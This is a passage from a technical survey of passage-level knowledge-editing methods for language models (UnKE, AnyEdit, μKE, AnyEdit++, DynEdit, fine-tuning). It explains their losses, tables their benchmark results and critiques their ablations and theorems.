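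$$\begin{aligned} L(\theta) ={} & \sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{p}\lVert g_\theta(s^i_{\le p}) - g_{\theta_0}(s^i_{\le p})\rVert^2 && \text{(ordinary text)}\\ & + \sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\lVert g_\theta(x_{\le j}) - g_{\theta_0}(x_{\le j})\rVert^2 && \text{(earlier question tokens)}\\ & + \lVert g_\theta(x_{\le n}) - (h_n^7 + \delta^*)\rVert^2 && \text{(target)} \end{aligned}$$

The ordinary-text term keeps layer 7's output the same for every token of $C$ sampled texts. The earlier-token term does the same for every token of the question except the last, and the target term moves the last token's state to its new value. As Jiang and colleagues point out, no formula gives the best weights for an entire layer, so UnKE uses gradient descent. Deng and colleagues ran 50 steps, each with 20 texts drawn at random from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses.

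This loss does not include the words of the passage or the upper layers. Those layers stay frozen, so if layer 7 still gives all its old outputs for an input, the model gives exactly its old answer. This makes hidden states convenient to preserve, but the loss preserves them only on the sampled texts. ROME and MEMIT use about 100,000 Wikipedia samples for the same purpose.

The small sample also makes the target easier to reach. If each text has 100 tokens, the ordinary-text term constrains 2,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers at each step, about 8 million numbers in total. A layer with 202 million weights can probably meet those constraints and still reach the target, whereas MEMIT's formula typically produces only part of δ at each layer.

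The number of weights alone does not explain UnKE's advantage, because the five down-projections that MEMIT changes in Llama-2-7B hold about 225 million weights, slightly more than UnKE trains. But for a single passage, MEMIT's update to each matrix can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to that matrix's output, whatever the input, a restriction that UnKE's update does not have.

### What each part contributes

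On UnKEBench, Deng and colleagues measured an embedding similarity of 99.61 for Llama-2-7B-Chat edited with UnKE, compared with about 76 for ROME and MEMIT. They then removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version of UnKE | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.61 | 93.09 |
| Training only the feed-forward block | 95.43 | 87.87 |
| Training only attention | 92.66 | 81.62 |
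| Without the ordinary-text term | 99.00 | 94.94 |
| Without the earlier-token term | 21.19 | 26.27 |
| Without either of these terms | 9.32 | 9.79 |

The earlier-token term matters by far the most. Without it, the edited model does much worse than the unedited Llama-3-8B, which scores 63.18 on the same passages, so the edit has damaged its ability to answer at all. UnKE searches for δ with the earlier question tokens in their original states, and the upper layers attend to those states along with the new one. If training shifts them, the target state is no longer in the context it was computed for. Without this term, the loss also does little to stop layer 7 from pushing the states of all the question tokens towards the target.

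In the first version of *UnKE*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) called this the "Key Paraphrase Loss" and expected it to produce the right state for reworded questions as well. In the ICLR version, they renamed it "Key Causal Loss" and justified it by the need to preserve context. The formula is the same in both versions and contains only the tokens of the original question, so it doesn't train the model on other wordings. ROUGE-L shows the effect more clearly than embedding similarity does, falling from 98.73 for the original question to 77.70 for the reworded one.

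Removing the ordinary-text term raises the reworded ROUGE-L score to 83.20, plausibly because the term confines the change to inputs very close to the original question. It is hard to tell from these tests what the term protects. The MMLU score is 29.78 before the edit, 29.68 with the full method and 29.44 without the term. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25. Even the model trained without either preservation term scores 27.62, although its answers to the edited questions are useless.

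Deng and colleagues take the results for attention and the feed-forward block as further evidence that models store knowledge in both. The results may show only that both blocks add to the hidden state, so either can supply most of δ. Training the feed-forward block alone beats MEMIT by almost 20 points, so most of UnKE's advantage over MEMIT does not depend on attention.

UnKE's results depend on the choice of layer, whereas MEMIT's curve is flat. ROUGE-L on the original questions is 98.73 at layers 7 and 8, but 85.42 at layer 10 and 63.57 at layer 12. Deng and colleagues suggest that in deeper layers the hidden state already contains the answer, which makes it hard to replace. Another reason may be that fewer layers remain to turn the new state into a passage. Layer 8 does better than layer 7 on reworded questions (82.13 compared with 77.70), so the default is not clearly the best choice.

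On short facts in the KEBench test, UnKE answered 94.3% of the original questions and 86.4% of the reworded ones correctly while editing at the end of the question. ROME and MEMIT both stayed below 45% when editing at that position, so their weakness there probably came from how they update the weights rather than from the choice of token. However, UnKE did more damage to neighbouring facts than ROME in its usual form. UnKE's accuracy was 90.4% on unrelated questions about the edited fact's subject and 68.8% on those about the object, compared with 96.8% and 76.8% for ROME.

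### Human ratings

Deng and colleagues had three annotators rate the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The annotators had experience with knowledge editing but had not worked on the project. UnKE averaged 4.78 for correctness, 4.72 for similarity to the passage and 4.70 for coherence. ROME averaged 3.39, 3.59 and 3.64, and MEMIT 3.25, 3.70 and 3.72. Two fine-tuned models whose output had collapsed scored below 1.5 on all three criteria. Agreement between the annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.57 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

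The gap between UnKE and the other methods is large enough to be convincing, but the absolute ratings look too high. ROME and MEMIT score above 3 for correctness, even though Deng and colleagues describe the details in these methods' answers about Strachey as almost entirely incorrect.

The ratings also seem to come from an earlier version of the method. Deng and colleagues reported the same ratings in the first version of the paper, where UnKE's embedding similarity was 93.29 and its ROUGE-L score was 82.44. The loss did not change between the versions, so the later improvement presumably came from the training settings or the code. If the annotators rated the earlier output, their ratings may understate the published method's performance.

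### Many passages at once, or one after another

In batch editing, UnKE first finds a separate target state for each passage. It then trains layer 7 on all of them together, with an earlier-token term and a target term for every question. Deng and colleagues tested batches of up to 64 passages and measured these ROUGE-L scores:

| Passages per update | Edit success | Paraphrase score |
|---|---|---|
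| 1 | 98.73 | 77.70 |
| 4 | 98.93 | 70.54 |
| 16 | 99.25 | 63.22 |
| 64 | 99.48 | 60.50 |

The model recites all 64 passages almost perfectly when asked the original questions. The loss on reworded questions is 17 points, though Deng and colleagues describe it as slight. With more passages, layer 7 has to map many similar questions to different target states, and it may learn to distinguish them by details of wording that a paraphrase changes. A batch of 64 passages is small compared with the 10,000 short facts that MEMIT can write in one update.

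The UnKE paper tested sequential editing by writing the first 64 passages of UnKEBench into one model, one after another. Every method got worse as the edits accumulated, but UnKE held up better than ROME, MEMIT and the two fine-tuning baselines. The paper reports these results only as curves, without the numbers. Some decline is to be expected, because when UnKE trains layer 7 on the 64th passage, no term in the loss refers to the 63 earlier questions, and the random Alpaca texts protect them only indirectly. AlphaEdit does have a term for the keys of earlier edits.

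### How UnKE differs from fine-tuning one layer

Xiong and colleagues class UnKE as a locate-and-edit method, while noting that it updates all the parameters of a single layer. The label fits awkwardly. UnKE does not locate anything for a given passage, because the layer and the token are fixed in advance, and it finds its new weights by gradient descent. Localized fine-tuning could train the same 202 million weights with the same optimiser. The difference lies in the loss:

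| Method | What the weights have to fit | How the method finds them | What the objective preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | A target hidden state | Formula | Outputs for keys from Wikipedia text |
| UnKE | A target hidden state | Gradient descent | Layer 7's outputs on sampled text and earlier question tokens |
| Plain fine-tuning of layer 7 | The words of the passage | Gradient descent | Nothing |

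Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*. They separate editors that optimise selected weights directly on the passage from editors that use a formula or gradient descent to make the weights produce target hidden states, and they put UnKE in the second group.

The preservation terms are a less fundamental difference than the target, because anyone could add the ordinary-text term to a fine-tuning loss. If UnKE beats plain fine-tuning of a layer, the reason could be the hidden-state target or the protection of other outputs. To isolate the target's effect, one would have to compare UnKE with training the same layer on the passage's words, using the same preservation terms.

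The intermediate target can be tested by inserting it by hand into the frozen model. If the model then fails to recite the passage, training layer 7 to match the target more closely is unlikely to help. The target also reduces the problem from fitting a long text to fitting a few vectors at one layer, where the new state and the states to be preserved are measured in the same units.

A drawback of UnKE is that it trains toward one state when many others might produce the same passage. Suppose hidden states had two numbers, and the upper layers produced the passage whenever the first number was at least 2. If the target were $(2, 1)$, the state $(2, -3)$ would work but have a squared error of 16, while $(1.5, 1)$ would fail with a squared error of only 0.25. Fine-tuning would leave $(2, -3)$ alone and correct $(1.5, 1)$, because its loss depends on the words that come out. UnKE trains the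 layer without using those words, so it has to match the target closely in every direction, including those that don't affect the answer.

The target also covers a single position, so UnKE has to put everything the upper layers need into the state of the question's last token. Fine-tuning layer 7 on a passage can instead teach the layer to add information at each token of the text. *ManiEdit* (2026) observes that a single key and target value is often not enough for long-form text, and Jiang and colleagues found that UnKE's scores also decline once the text passes a certain length.

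## Editing a passage chunk by chunk: AnyEdit, μKE and AnyEdit++

MEMIT and UnKE both put the whole passage into one hidden state. AnyEdit, which Jiang and colleagues presented at ICML 2025, cuts the passage into chunks and gives each chunk its own hidden state. It changes only the positions of the target states and how much text each has to produce, so it can be added to MEMIT, AlphaEdit or UnKE.

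### The four steps

The first step splits the passage $Y$ into chunks $Y_1, \dots, Y_K$. AnyEdit allows cuts at sentence ends, but the main experiments use fixed-length chunks with no overlap, 40 tokens long for Llama-3-8B and 50 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The second step picks an anchor for each chunk, which is the token just before it. The first chunk's anchor is the last token of the question, and every later chunk's anchor is the last token of the preceding chunk. (The AnyEdit paper's description of this step names the last token of the chunk itself. That can't be right, because a token's hidden state affects only what comes after it, and the paper's introduction has the anchor in the right place.)

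The third step searches for a change to each anchor's hidden state, in order:

$$\delta_k^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; -\log P_{f(h_1+\delta_1^*,\,\dots,\,h_{k-1}+\delta_{k-1}^*,\,h_k+\delta)}(Y_k \mid X, Y_1, \dots, Y_{k-1})$$

The model reads the question and the correct text of all earlier chunks, and the changes already found stay in place. The formula in the AnyEdit paper leaves out these earlier changes, but *ManiEdit* includes them when describing the method.

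The fourth step changes the weights once for all anchors together. With MEMIT as the base method, this step uses MEMIT's batch formula, but with keys from several points in one passage instead of from separate facts.

### A 120-token passage in three chunks

For a passage of 120 tokens, AnyEdit runs three searches:

| Search | What the model reads | Anchor | What it should produce |
|---|---|---|---|
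| 1 | The question | Last token of the question | Passage tokens 1 to 40 |
| 2 | The question and tokens 1 to 40 | Token 40 | Tokens 41 to 80 |
| 3 | The question and tokens 1 to 80 | Token 80 | Tokens 81 to 120 |

AnyEdit then collects the three keys and three changes and writes them into the down-projections of layers 4 to 8.

When someone later asks the question, the prompt contains none of the passage. The edited weights shift the hidden state at the question's last token, and the model writes the first 40 tokens. If all 40 are correct, the context matches the one AnyEdit used in the second search, so the down-projections receive roughly the second key and return a value that starts tokens 41 to 80. Those tokens then cue the next chunk in the same way, and so on through the passage.

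The cue fails if the model makes a mistake before reaching it. Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *μKE*, print a 12-line poem about rain that AnyEdit failed to write into Qwen2.5-7B. The edited model gets the first line right, ends the second with "so spread" instead of "widespread", and drifts into a different poem. The mistake comes well inside the first chunk, so the model never reaches the second anchor in the intended context. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *DynEdit*, plotted errors by position and found more generally that AnyEdit's errors build up towards the end of a passage, especially a long one.

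The arrangement may help with reworded questions because only the first anchor is in the question. Once the model has written the first chunk correctly, the later keys depend mostly on the words of the passage, although the question's wording can still affect them through attention.

### What the chain-rule argument establishes

Jiang and colleagues justify AnyEdit with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They claim that searching for δ is equivalent to maximising the mutual information between question and passage, given the edited hidden states $h'$. The chain rule splits this quantity into one term per chunk. For three chunks, it gives

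$$I(X; Y \mid h') = I(X; Y_1 \mid h') + I(X; Y_2 \mid Y_1, h') + I(X; Y_3 \mid Y_1, Y_2, h')$$

They then simplify the term for chunk $k$ to $I(X, Y_{<k}; Y_k \mid h'_k)$, where $Y_{<k}$ stands for all the earlier chunks. Because this term contains only one edited state, they conclude that each chunk can have its own edit without interference from the others.

The proof's chain rule is correct, but the steps around it are not. Suppose δ makes the model recite the passage with certainty, whatever the question is. The loss is then zero, its best possible value, but the mutual information is also zero, its worst, because the output no longer depends on the question. Minimizing the loss is therefore not equivalent to maximizing the mutual information. The proof treats them as equivalent by dropping a term on the grounds that it doesn't affect the choice of $h'$, although $h'$ appears in that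 term.

The simplification also wrongly assumes that a later hidden state carries no information about earlier text because it cannot influence that text. The hidden state at token 80 is computed from tokens 1 to 80, so it can reveal a great deal about them. The last step discards $I(Y_{<k}; Y_k \mid h'_k)$, the information that earlier chunks carry about the next one given $h'_k$, which is rarely zero in a coherent passage.

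AnyEdit doesn't need any of this, because the product rule for a passage's probability holds exactly for any language model, whether the passage is split into single tokens or chunks. The rule supports fitting each chunk with the correct earlier text in context. It doesn't show that one weight update can produce all the target states at once, or that $\delta_1$ should be chosen without regard to chunks 2 and 3.

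### What chunking adds to each method

"AnyEdit" without an asterisk usually refers to chunking combined with MEMIT's closed-form update. AnyEdit* combines chunking with UnKE, so it trains all of layer 7 to reach a target state at every anchor instead of only at the end of the question.

Jiang and colleagues tested each base method with and without chunking on UnKEBench. These are the ROUGE-L scores:

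| Base method and model | Edit success, without → with chunks | Paraphrase score, without → with chunks |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Llama-3-8B | 30.49 → 92.96 | 28.65 → 85.91 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B | 26.59 → 80.92 | 25.92 → 72.22 |
| UnKE, Llama-3-8B | 93.33 → 99.68 | 78.42 → 85.75 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.04 → 94.89 | 34.07 → 79.98 |
| AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.77 → 98.14 | 38.26 → 83.40 |
| UnKE, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.01 → 98.82 | 67.00 → 82.60 |

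Editing in chunks raises MEMIT from barely better than the unedited model to about the level of plain UnKE. UnKE has less room to improve, but without chunks it can still lose details. In one example, the passage says that the journalist John Mayne has worked for over a decade and written for *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. After editing with UnKE, the model's output says that he has worked for several years and written for a number of publications. The model edited with AnyEdit reproduces the passage exactly.

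The paper's main table lists AnyEdit's paraphrase score on Llama-3-8B as 95.60, but its appendix lists 85.91. In the appendix, 95.60 is the embedding similarity for the same test, so the main table probably has that number in the wrong column.

Reworded questions remain difficult on AKEW's CounterFact passages. Chunking raises MEMIT's ROUGE-L on Llama-3-8B from 32.20 to 95.87 for the original questions, but only from 16.10 to 46.00 for the reworded ones. If a rewording changes the first key too much, the model doesn't start the passage, so the later anchors don't help.

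Jiang and colleagues found that scores fall once chunks exceed a certain length, because a single hidden state again has to produce too much text. Shorter chunks are easier to fit but require more searches. They recommend 40 tokens as a compromise, which is close to the length at which MEMIT's scores begin to drop sharply, about 30 tokens.

### Fitting early anchors to later text

Su and colleagues object that AnyEdit chooses each change for its own chunk alone. The hidden state at the end of the question influences the whole answer, but the search for $\delta_1$ ignores everything after token 40. $\delta_1$ then stays in place, unchanged, during the later searches, which can adapt to it.

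Let $\ell_k$ be the negative log-probability of chunk $k$. Training all three changes together on $\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \ell_3$ would give $\delta_1$ a gradient from every chunk, whereas AnyEdit uses only the gradient from $\ell_1$. When Su and colleagues tried joint training, it did worse than training the changes one anchor at a time, in order. They suspect that joint training is harder because the search space is larger and because the cap on the size of δ pulls each change back after every step.

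Their method, μKE, keeps AnyEdit's order but nests the targets like Matryoshka dolls. For a passage in three chunks, the loss for the first change is

$$L(\delta_1) = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\lambda_{1,1}\,\ell_1 + \lambda_{1,2}(\ell_1 + \ell_2) + \lambda_{1,3}(\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \ell_3)\big]$$

If all the weights λ are 1, this equals $(3\ell_1 + 2\ell_2 + \ell_3)/3$. The first chunk counts most because no later anchor can help produce it, while chunks 2 and 3 will get their own anchors. The second change is fitted to $(2\ell_2 + \ell_3)/2$, and the third to $\ell_3$ alone.

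The adaptive weights correct for targets that pull δ in different directions:

$$\lambda_{i,j} = 2 - \text{average of } \cos\big(\nabla \log P(Y_i),\; \nabla \log P(Y_i, \dots, Y_j)\big)$$

The average covers three trial steps of gradient descent on δ. A target whose gradient matches that of the first chunk gets a weight of 1, because improving the first chunk already improves it. A target with an unrelated gradient gets a weight of 2. If the three cosines are 1, 0.8 and 0.5, the weights are 1, 1.2 and 1.5, and the loss becomes $(3.7\ell_1 + 2.7\ell_2 + 1.5\ell_3)/3$. The third chunk's share of the total weight rises only from 17% to 19%.

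Su and colleagues ran AnyEdit again for comparison. With MEMIT as the base method on Llama-3-8B, the two measures of wording give different pictures:

| Test set and question | BLEU, AnyEdit → μKE | ROUGE-L, AnyEdit → μKE |
|---|---|---|
| UnKEBench, original | 77.91 → 90.24 | 90.36 → 91.75 |
| UnKEBench, reworded | 66.29 → 76.72 | 80.51 → 77.59 |
| AKEW CounterFact, original | 86.34 → 94.72 | 95.51 → 93.76 |
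| AKEW CounterFact, reworded | 39.48 → 41.22 | 46.26 → 37.40 |
| AKEW MQuAKE-CF, original | 87.28 → 90.53 | 94.28 → 89.79 |

BLEU rises in every row, by up to 12.33 points, but ROUGE-L falls in four of the five. One possible reason is that AnyEdit's answers contain most of the passage but also extra text, which would lower BLEU but not a recall-based ROUGE-L. The results are clearer on Qwen2.5-7B, where μKE raises both measures on the original questions in all three sets. On UnKEBench, ROUGE-L rises from 91.68 to 97.02.

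Some of μKE's gain over AnyEdit could come from its shorter chunks. μKE used chunks of 30 tokens on Llama-3-8B and 20 on Qwen2.5-7B, while AnyEdit kept its settings of 40 and 50. A separate comparison gave every method 20-token chunks, the same learning rate and the same number of steps. Results with the nested loss and adaptive weights still varied least with passage length. Both nested versions also beat a simpler loss that fits each change to all the remaining text equally. The order of the nesting therefore seems to matter, as well as the inclusion of later text.

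μKE* does for UnKE what μKE does for MEMIT, and it comes close to perfect recitation, with a ROUGE-L of 99.79 on Llama-3-8B and 99.24 on Qwen2.5-7B. On reworded questions, however, μKE* scores only 48.33 on Qwen2.5-7B and AnyEdit* 50.96, both below the 67.00 that Jiang and colleagues had reported for plain UnKE (and far below their 82.60 for AnyEdit*). Su and colleagues suggest that fitting the original question so closely comes at the expense of other wordings.

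### Cutting where the text surprises the model

AnyEdit and μKE cut after a fixed number of tokens, wherever that falls. In one maths solution, AnyEdit's cut separates "since 6 is the product of" from "2 and 3". AnyEdit++, which Tian and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, uses the model's own predictions to choose the cuts. The unedited model reads the passage and gives each token a surprisal:

$$S(y_t) = -\log_2 P(y_t \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

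A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about 10 bits. For a passage of $L$ tokens, AnyEdit++ starts chunks at the $L/40$ (rounded up) tokens with the highest surprisal. If none of these is among the first three tokens, it moves one cut there so that the opening has an anchor. The rest of the procedure is the same as in AnyEdit. In the maths solution, the cut now comes after the full stop.

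The 120-token passage still has three chunks, but they could be 15, 70 and 35 tokens long. The rule doesn't limit chunk length, even though AnyEdit's results show that long chunks are harder to write.

In practice, AnyEdit++ uses plain surprisal, although Tian and colleagues call the method Bayesian surprise. They define Bayesian surprise as the divergence between the model's predictions for the next token before and after it reads $y_t$, and treat surprisal as an approximation that takes less compute. The two can differ completely. After "San Fran", the model is almost certain that "cisco" comes next, so the surprisal of "cisco" is close to zero. Once it has read "cisco", it predicts something else entirely, so the divergence is large.

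### How anchors leak into one another

The theory behind AnyEdit++ concerns the shared weight update. Tian and colleagues write out what the update returns for the key $k_j$ of one anchor:

$$\Delta k_j = \delta_j\,(k_j^T A k_j) + \sum_{t \neq j} \delta_t\,(k_t^T A k_j), \qquad A = \Big(C + \sum_i k_i k_i^T\Big)^{-1}$$

The first part is the anchor's own change, scaled down. The sum is crosstalk, meaning changes intended for other anchors that arrive here as well. Its size has the bound

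$$\lVert \text{crosstalk at } j \rVert \;\le\; \sum_{t \neq j} \lVert \delta_t \rVert\, \alpha_{tj}, \qquad \alpha_{tj} = |k_t^T A k_j|$$

Take two anchors with the keys $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$. Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.8. If $C$ is the identity matrix, then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 1.36 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \frac{1}{3.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 2.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

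which gives $k_1^T A k_1 = 0.40$ and $k_1^T A k_2 = 0.24$. Each anchor receives 40% of its own change and 24% of the other's. If the changes are $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$, the first anchor moves by only $(0, 0.33)$, a sixth of what it should. With keys at right angles, each anchor would get 50% of its own change and none of the other's.

The bound is correct, but Tian and colleagues are wrong to state that $\alpha_{tj}$ is also proportional to the cosine between the keys. In the example, halving the cosine to 0.4 cuts the leak by more than half, from 24% to 10%. Reducing the weight on preservation has a much larger effect. If $C$ is one hundredth of the identity, the leak at a cosine of 0.8 is 2%, and each anchor gets 97% of its own change. The update can separate two similar keys if the preservation term allows a large enough change to the matrix. In a real model, $C$ also discounts directions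 that ordinary text uses heavily, so two keys with a high plain cosine may interfere very little.

Tian and colleagues used a separate embedding model to measure how similar the chunks of a passage are to one another. The average cosine similarity was 0.594 with fixed cuts and 0.509 with surprisal cuts. These figures measure similarity between the chunks' text, not between their keys. Tian and colleagues also show heatmaps of the keys from Llama-3.1-8B, in which surprisal cuts produce visibly less similar anchors.

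According to a second theorem, the prediction of a token is more sensitive to the hidden state just before it than to any earlier one. The proof assumes that attention to any single distant token is weak, which is usually but not always true. Since AnyEdit also puts its anchors directly before their chunks, the theorem alone gives no reason to prefer one set of cuts over another. It could still help explain AnyEdit++, because the tokens that are hardest for the model to predict come directly after an anchor, where the edit has the most control.

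### Whether the theorems explain the gains

On EditEverything, with MEMIT's update in every case, Tian and colleagues report these average BLEU scores:

| Model | MEMIT | AnyEdit | AnyEdit++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.61 | 72.64 | 75.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.47 | 81.81 | 85.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.64 | 42.30 | 50.13 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, splitting the passage adds 30 points and choosing better places to cut it adds 2.4. The theorems are about where to cut, so they don't explain the larger gain. The gains from better cuts are also uneven. The score for code on Llama-2-7B rises from 50.78 to 70.50 and the score for poems on Qwen2.5-7B from 56.63 to 68.14, but the score for chemistry on Llama-3.1-8B rises only from 81.35 to 81.49.

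Crosstalk could account for some of this. If the keys in the two-anchor example had cosines of 0.594 and 0.509, the leak would be 16% and 14%, respectively. Even this small difference could cause a wrong token that leads to further errors in the rest of the passage. The bound cannot predict how often this happens or explain why Llama-2-7B gains three times as much as Llama-3.1-8B. A better test would compute $\alpha_{tj}$ for both sets of cuts and check whether the passages with the largest drop in crosstalk also improve the most. Random cuts with the same number of chunks would be a useful control.

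Tian and colleagues also tested AnyEdit++ on QwQ-Edit, a set of 300 maths problems with worked answers by QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering. Most of these texts are longer than anything in EditEverything. AnyEdit++ beat AnyEdit on BLEU and embedding similarity in every group, whether the texts were grouped by length or by "logical density", the number of words such as "therefore", "step" and "so" per 100 words. The test used only Qwen2.5-7B. The advantage on long texts is more convincing than the result for logical density, because a long passage has many anchors that can interfere, while counts of such words reflect style more than logic.

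Later work suggests that an anchor's leverage matters too. *ManiEdit* scores each possible anchor by its leverage, $k^T\,(\mathbb{E}[k_x k_x^T])^{-1} k$. Dividing this by λ gives $s$, which determines how much of δ arrives in MEMIT's update. In Llama-3-8B, a key with average leverage would receive 49% of its change, and a key with twice that leverage would receive 66%. Choosing high-leverage anchors therefore strengthens each anchor's own change, whereas AnyEdit++ aims to reduce leaks from the others. In a test that wrote up to 500 passages into the model one after another, using fixed cuts instead lowered *ManiEdit*'s ROUGE-L on reworded questions by an average of 4.62 points.

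DynEdit, a method from Fu and colleagues, lets the chunks overlap. It takes shorter steps where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain, so those stretches get more anchors. It also gives uncertain tokens more weight in the loss and, like μKE, includes some of the later text. On maths solutions in Llama-3-8B, DynEdit's ROUGE-L is 97.76, compared with 70.73 for AnyEdit. This is a much larger improvement than AnyEdit++ achieved by moving the cuts. Removing the variable steps hurt DynEdit's performance more than removing the token weights, which suggests that the density of anchors is important.

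DynEdit measures uncertainty by entropy, which depends on the probabilities the model gives to all possible next words, not on which word actually follows. This could be a weakness for false or updated facts. If the model gives "Apple" a very high probability as the maker of the iPhone 5, entropy is low just before the company's name, even though the edit has to make the model produce "Iveco" there. The surprisal of "Iveco" would be high, so AnyEdit++ would probably place an anchor directly before it.

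## Gradient fine-tuning, and why early reports said it failed

Gradient fine-tuning skips the search for target hidden states that UnKE, AnyEdit and their successors start with. It did badly in the first comparisons on passages, where some fine-tuned models scored lower than unedited ones. Later experiments suggest this was because a baseline called FT-L used a loss function that doesn't train the model to write the passage in order.

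### What training on a passage does

The plain objective, as used in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), sums $-\log P(y_t \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1};\, \theta)$ over the passage's tokens. This is the earlier loss without the division by $m$, so the same weights minimise it. Each token is predicted from the correct preceding text, even where the model would have written something else. The model processes the question and the whole passage at once, as *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) explains, and a mask stops each position from using later tokens. One pass therefore gives the loss for all 130 tokens of the Strachey passage.

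Giving the model the correct preceding tokens is a flaw in a test, but it does no harm in training if the loss gets low enough. If the loss summed over the passage is below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, each token's loss is also below $\ln 2$, so every token has a probability above one half and ranks first. When the model then generates the passage at a temperature near zero, it picks the right first token, which gives it the right context for the second, and so on to the end. For 130 tokens, this threshold is an average loss of about 0.005 per token. A higher loss can also be enough, because a token can rank first with a probability below one half.

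At each position, gradient descent raises the correct token's score (the number the model converts into a probability) in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.9 for a token with probability 0.1 and 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99. Training therefore concentrates on words to which the model assigns low probability, such as "Nottingham" in the Strachey passage.

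Some researchers replace $-\log p$ with $-p$, because the standard loss can overfit on long outputs. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* includes experiments with both losses. With $-p$, the size of the gradient on the token's logit is $p(1-p)$, which is only about 0.001 for a token with a probability of 0.001. This makes $-p$ look like a poor choice for editing, where the least expected words are often the ones that matter.

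The difference from MEMIT is easiest to see in a single down-projection $W$. Let $k_t$ be the key at token $t$ and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output there. The gradient for the matrix is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_t g_t k_t^T$$

The sum runs over the tokens of the question and the passage. For a single passage, MEMIT writes one change under one key in each matrix, and AnyEdit writes one per chunk. Fine-tuning can write a change at every token, without anyone choosing the anchors. But the formula has no counterpart to MEMIT's matrix $C$, which limits changes to the outputs for ordinary text.

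### The first results on passages

Deng and colleagues tried four kinds of fine-tuning on UnKEBench, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each cell gives the score for the original question, then for the reworded one:

| Method | What it trains | Embedding similarity | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-A | All layers | 2.56 / 2.58 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| FT-L | Layer 7 | 11.63 / 10.16 | 7.26 / 6.53 |
| LoRA | Adapters | 88.05 / 84.62 | 85.09 / 85.33 |
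| AdaLoRA | Adapters | 87.26 / 81.17 | 92.17 / 76.53 |

The UnKE paper described the results of FT-L and FT-A as underwhelming and as expected of traditional fine-tuning. But this first comparison already contained evidence that fine-tuning could write in a passage. LoRA, which is also gradient fine-tuning, was the best of all the baselines by embedding similarity, about 12 points ahead of ROME and MEMIT. AdaLoRA was ahead of LoRA on ROUGE-L for the original questions. On the reworded questions, LoRA scored 85.33, higher than the 77.70 of UnKE, the paper's own method.

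FT-L did a little better in Llama-3-8B, where Jiang and colleagues measured an embedding similarity of 40.31 and a ROUGE-L of 11.39. Xiong and colleagues reprint these figures next to the unedited model's 63.18 and 23.67. FT-L must have damaged the model's ability to answer, because just failing to learn the passage would have left the scores near those of the unedited model.

### What FT-L leaves out of the loss

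FT-L trains the feed-forward block of one layer, chosen by causal tracing, and limits how far any single weight can move. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) adds that FT-L trains only on the last token of the target answer. Xiong and colleagues describe the loss differently. They write in their main text that it covers only the "final prediction token", and in their list of settings they call it "prompt-last" and apply it at the last token of the prompt.

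The two descriptions by Xiong and colleagues fit together if the model reads only the question and training raises the probability of every passage token at that one position:

$$L_{\text{last}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(y_t \mid X;\, \theta)$$

This loss does not condition on the earlier passage tokens $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$, so it treats each token as if it came directly after the question. It is lowest when the model gives each token a probability equal to its share of the passage. For "the court and the council", that means 0.4 for "the" and 0.2 for each of the other three words. The model would start with "the" but would not have learned what comes next. Since the trained weights still make the passage's most common tokens more likely, the model might well go on repeating them.

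Yang and colleagues say the loss covered only the last token of the answer. If so, training on the Strachey passage would teach the model to write the final full stop but not the 129 tokens before it. That alone seems unlikely to lower the embedding similarity to 11.63, because the model could keep most of its usual answer. The drop fits the prompt-last version better, although large training steps on almost any loss can ruin a model.

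For a one-token answer, both versions are identical to the full loss, which may be why the problem was less obvious on short facts. In an appendix, Deng and colleagues report a success rate of 55.75% for FT-L on recent facts from Wikidata, compared with 100% for the variant FT-M. They did not include FT-M in their comparison on passages.

FT-M trains one layer's feed-forward block on all the tokens of the answer and masks the question, so the model isn't trained to produce it. Many of these researchers use a toolkit called EasyEdit. According to its guide, *An Easy-to-use Knowledge Editing Framework for Large Language Models*, EasyEdit's developers added FT-M in March 2024 on a user's advice. They noted at the time that it outperformed the FT-L implementation in ROME. The first version of the UnKE paper came out two months later.

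### Four choices, tested one at a time

Xiong and colleagues considered the failure of fine-tuning abnormal and looked for its cause. They edited single CounterFact passages from AKEW into Llama-3-8B-Instruct and varied four things:

- whether the loss covers only the final prediction token or all the tokens of the passage
- whether to train a single middle layer or every layer
- which matrices to train
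- whether to use the chat template, the fixed markers that show an instruction-trained model where the user's turn ends and its own begins

These are the results for direct fine-tuning with the chat template, in embedding similarity. The query and value matrices belong to attention.

| Layers | Matrices | Overall, final-token loss | Overall, full loss | Edit success, full loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
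| One | Down-projection | 37.55 | 85.09 | 100.00 |
| One | Query, value | 12.84 | 84.51 | 100.00 |
| One | Query, value, down-projection | 20.46 | 83.29 | 100.00 |
| All | Down-projection | 2.90 | 13.26 | 18.35 |
| All | Query, value | 2.73 | 63.09 | 89.30 |
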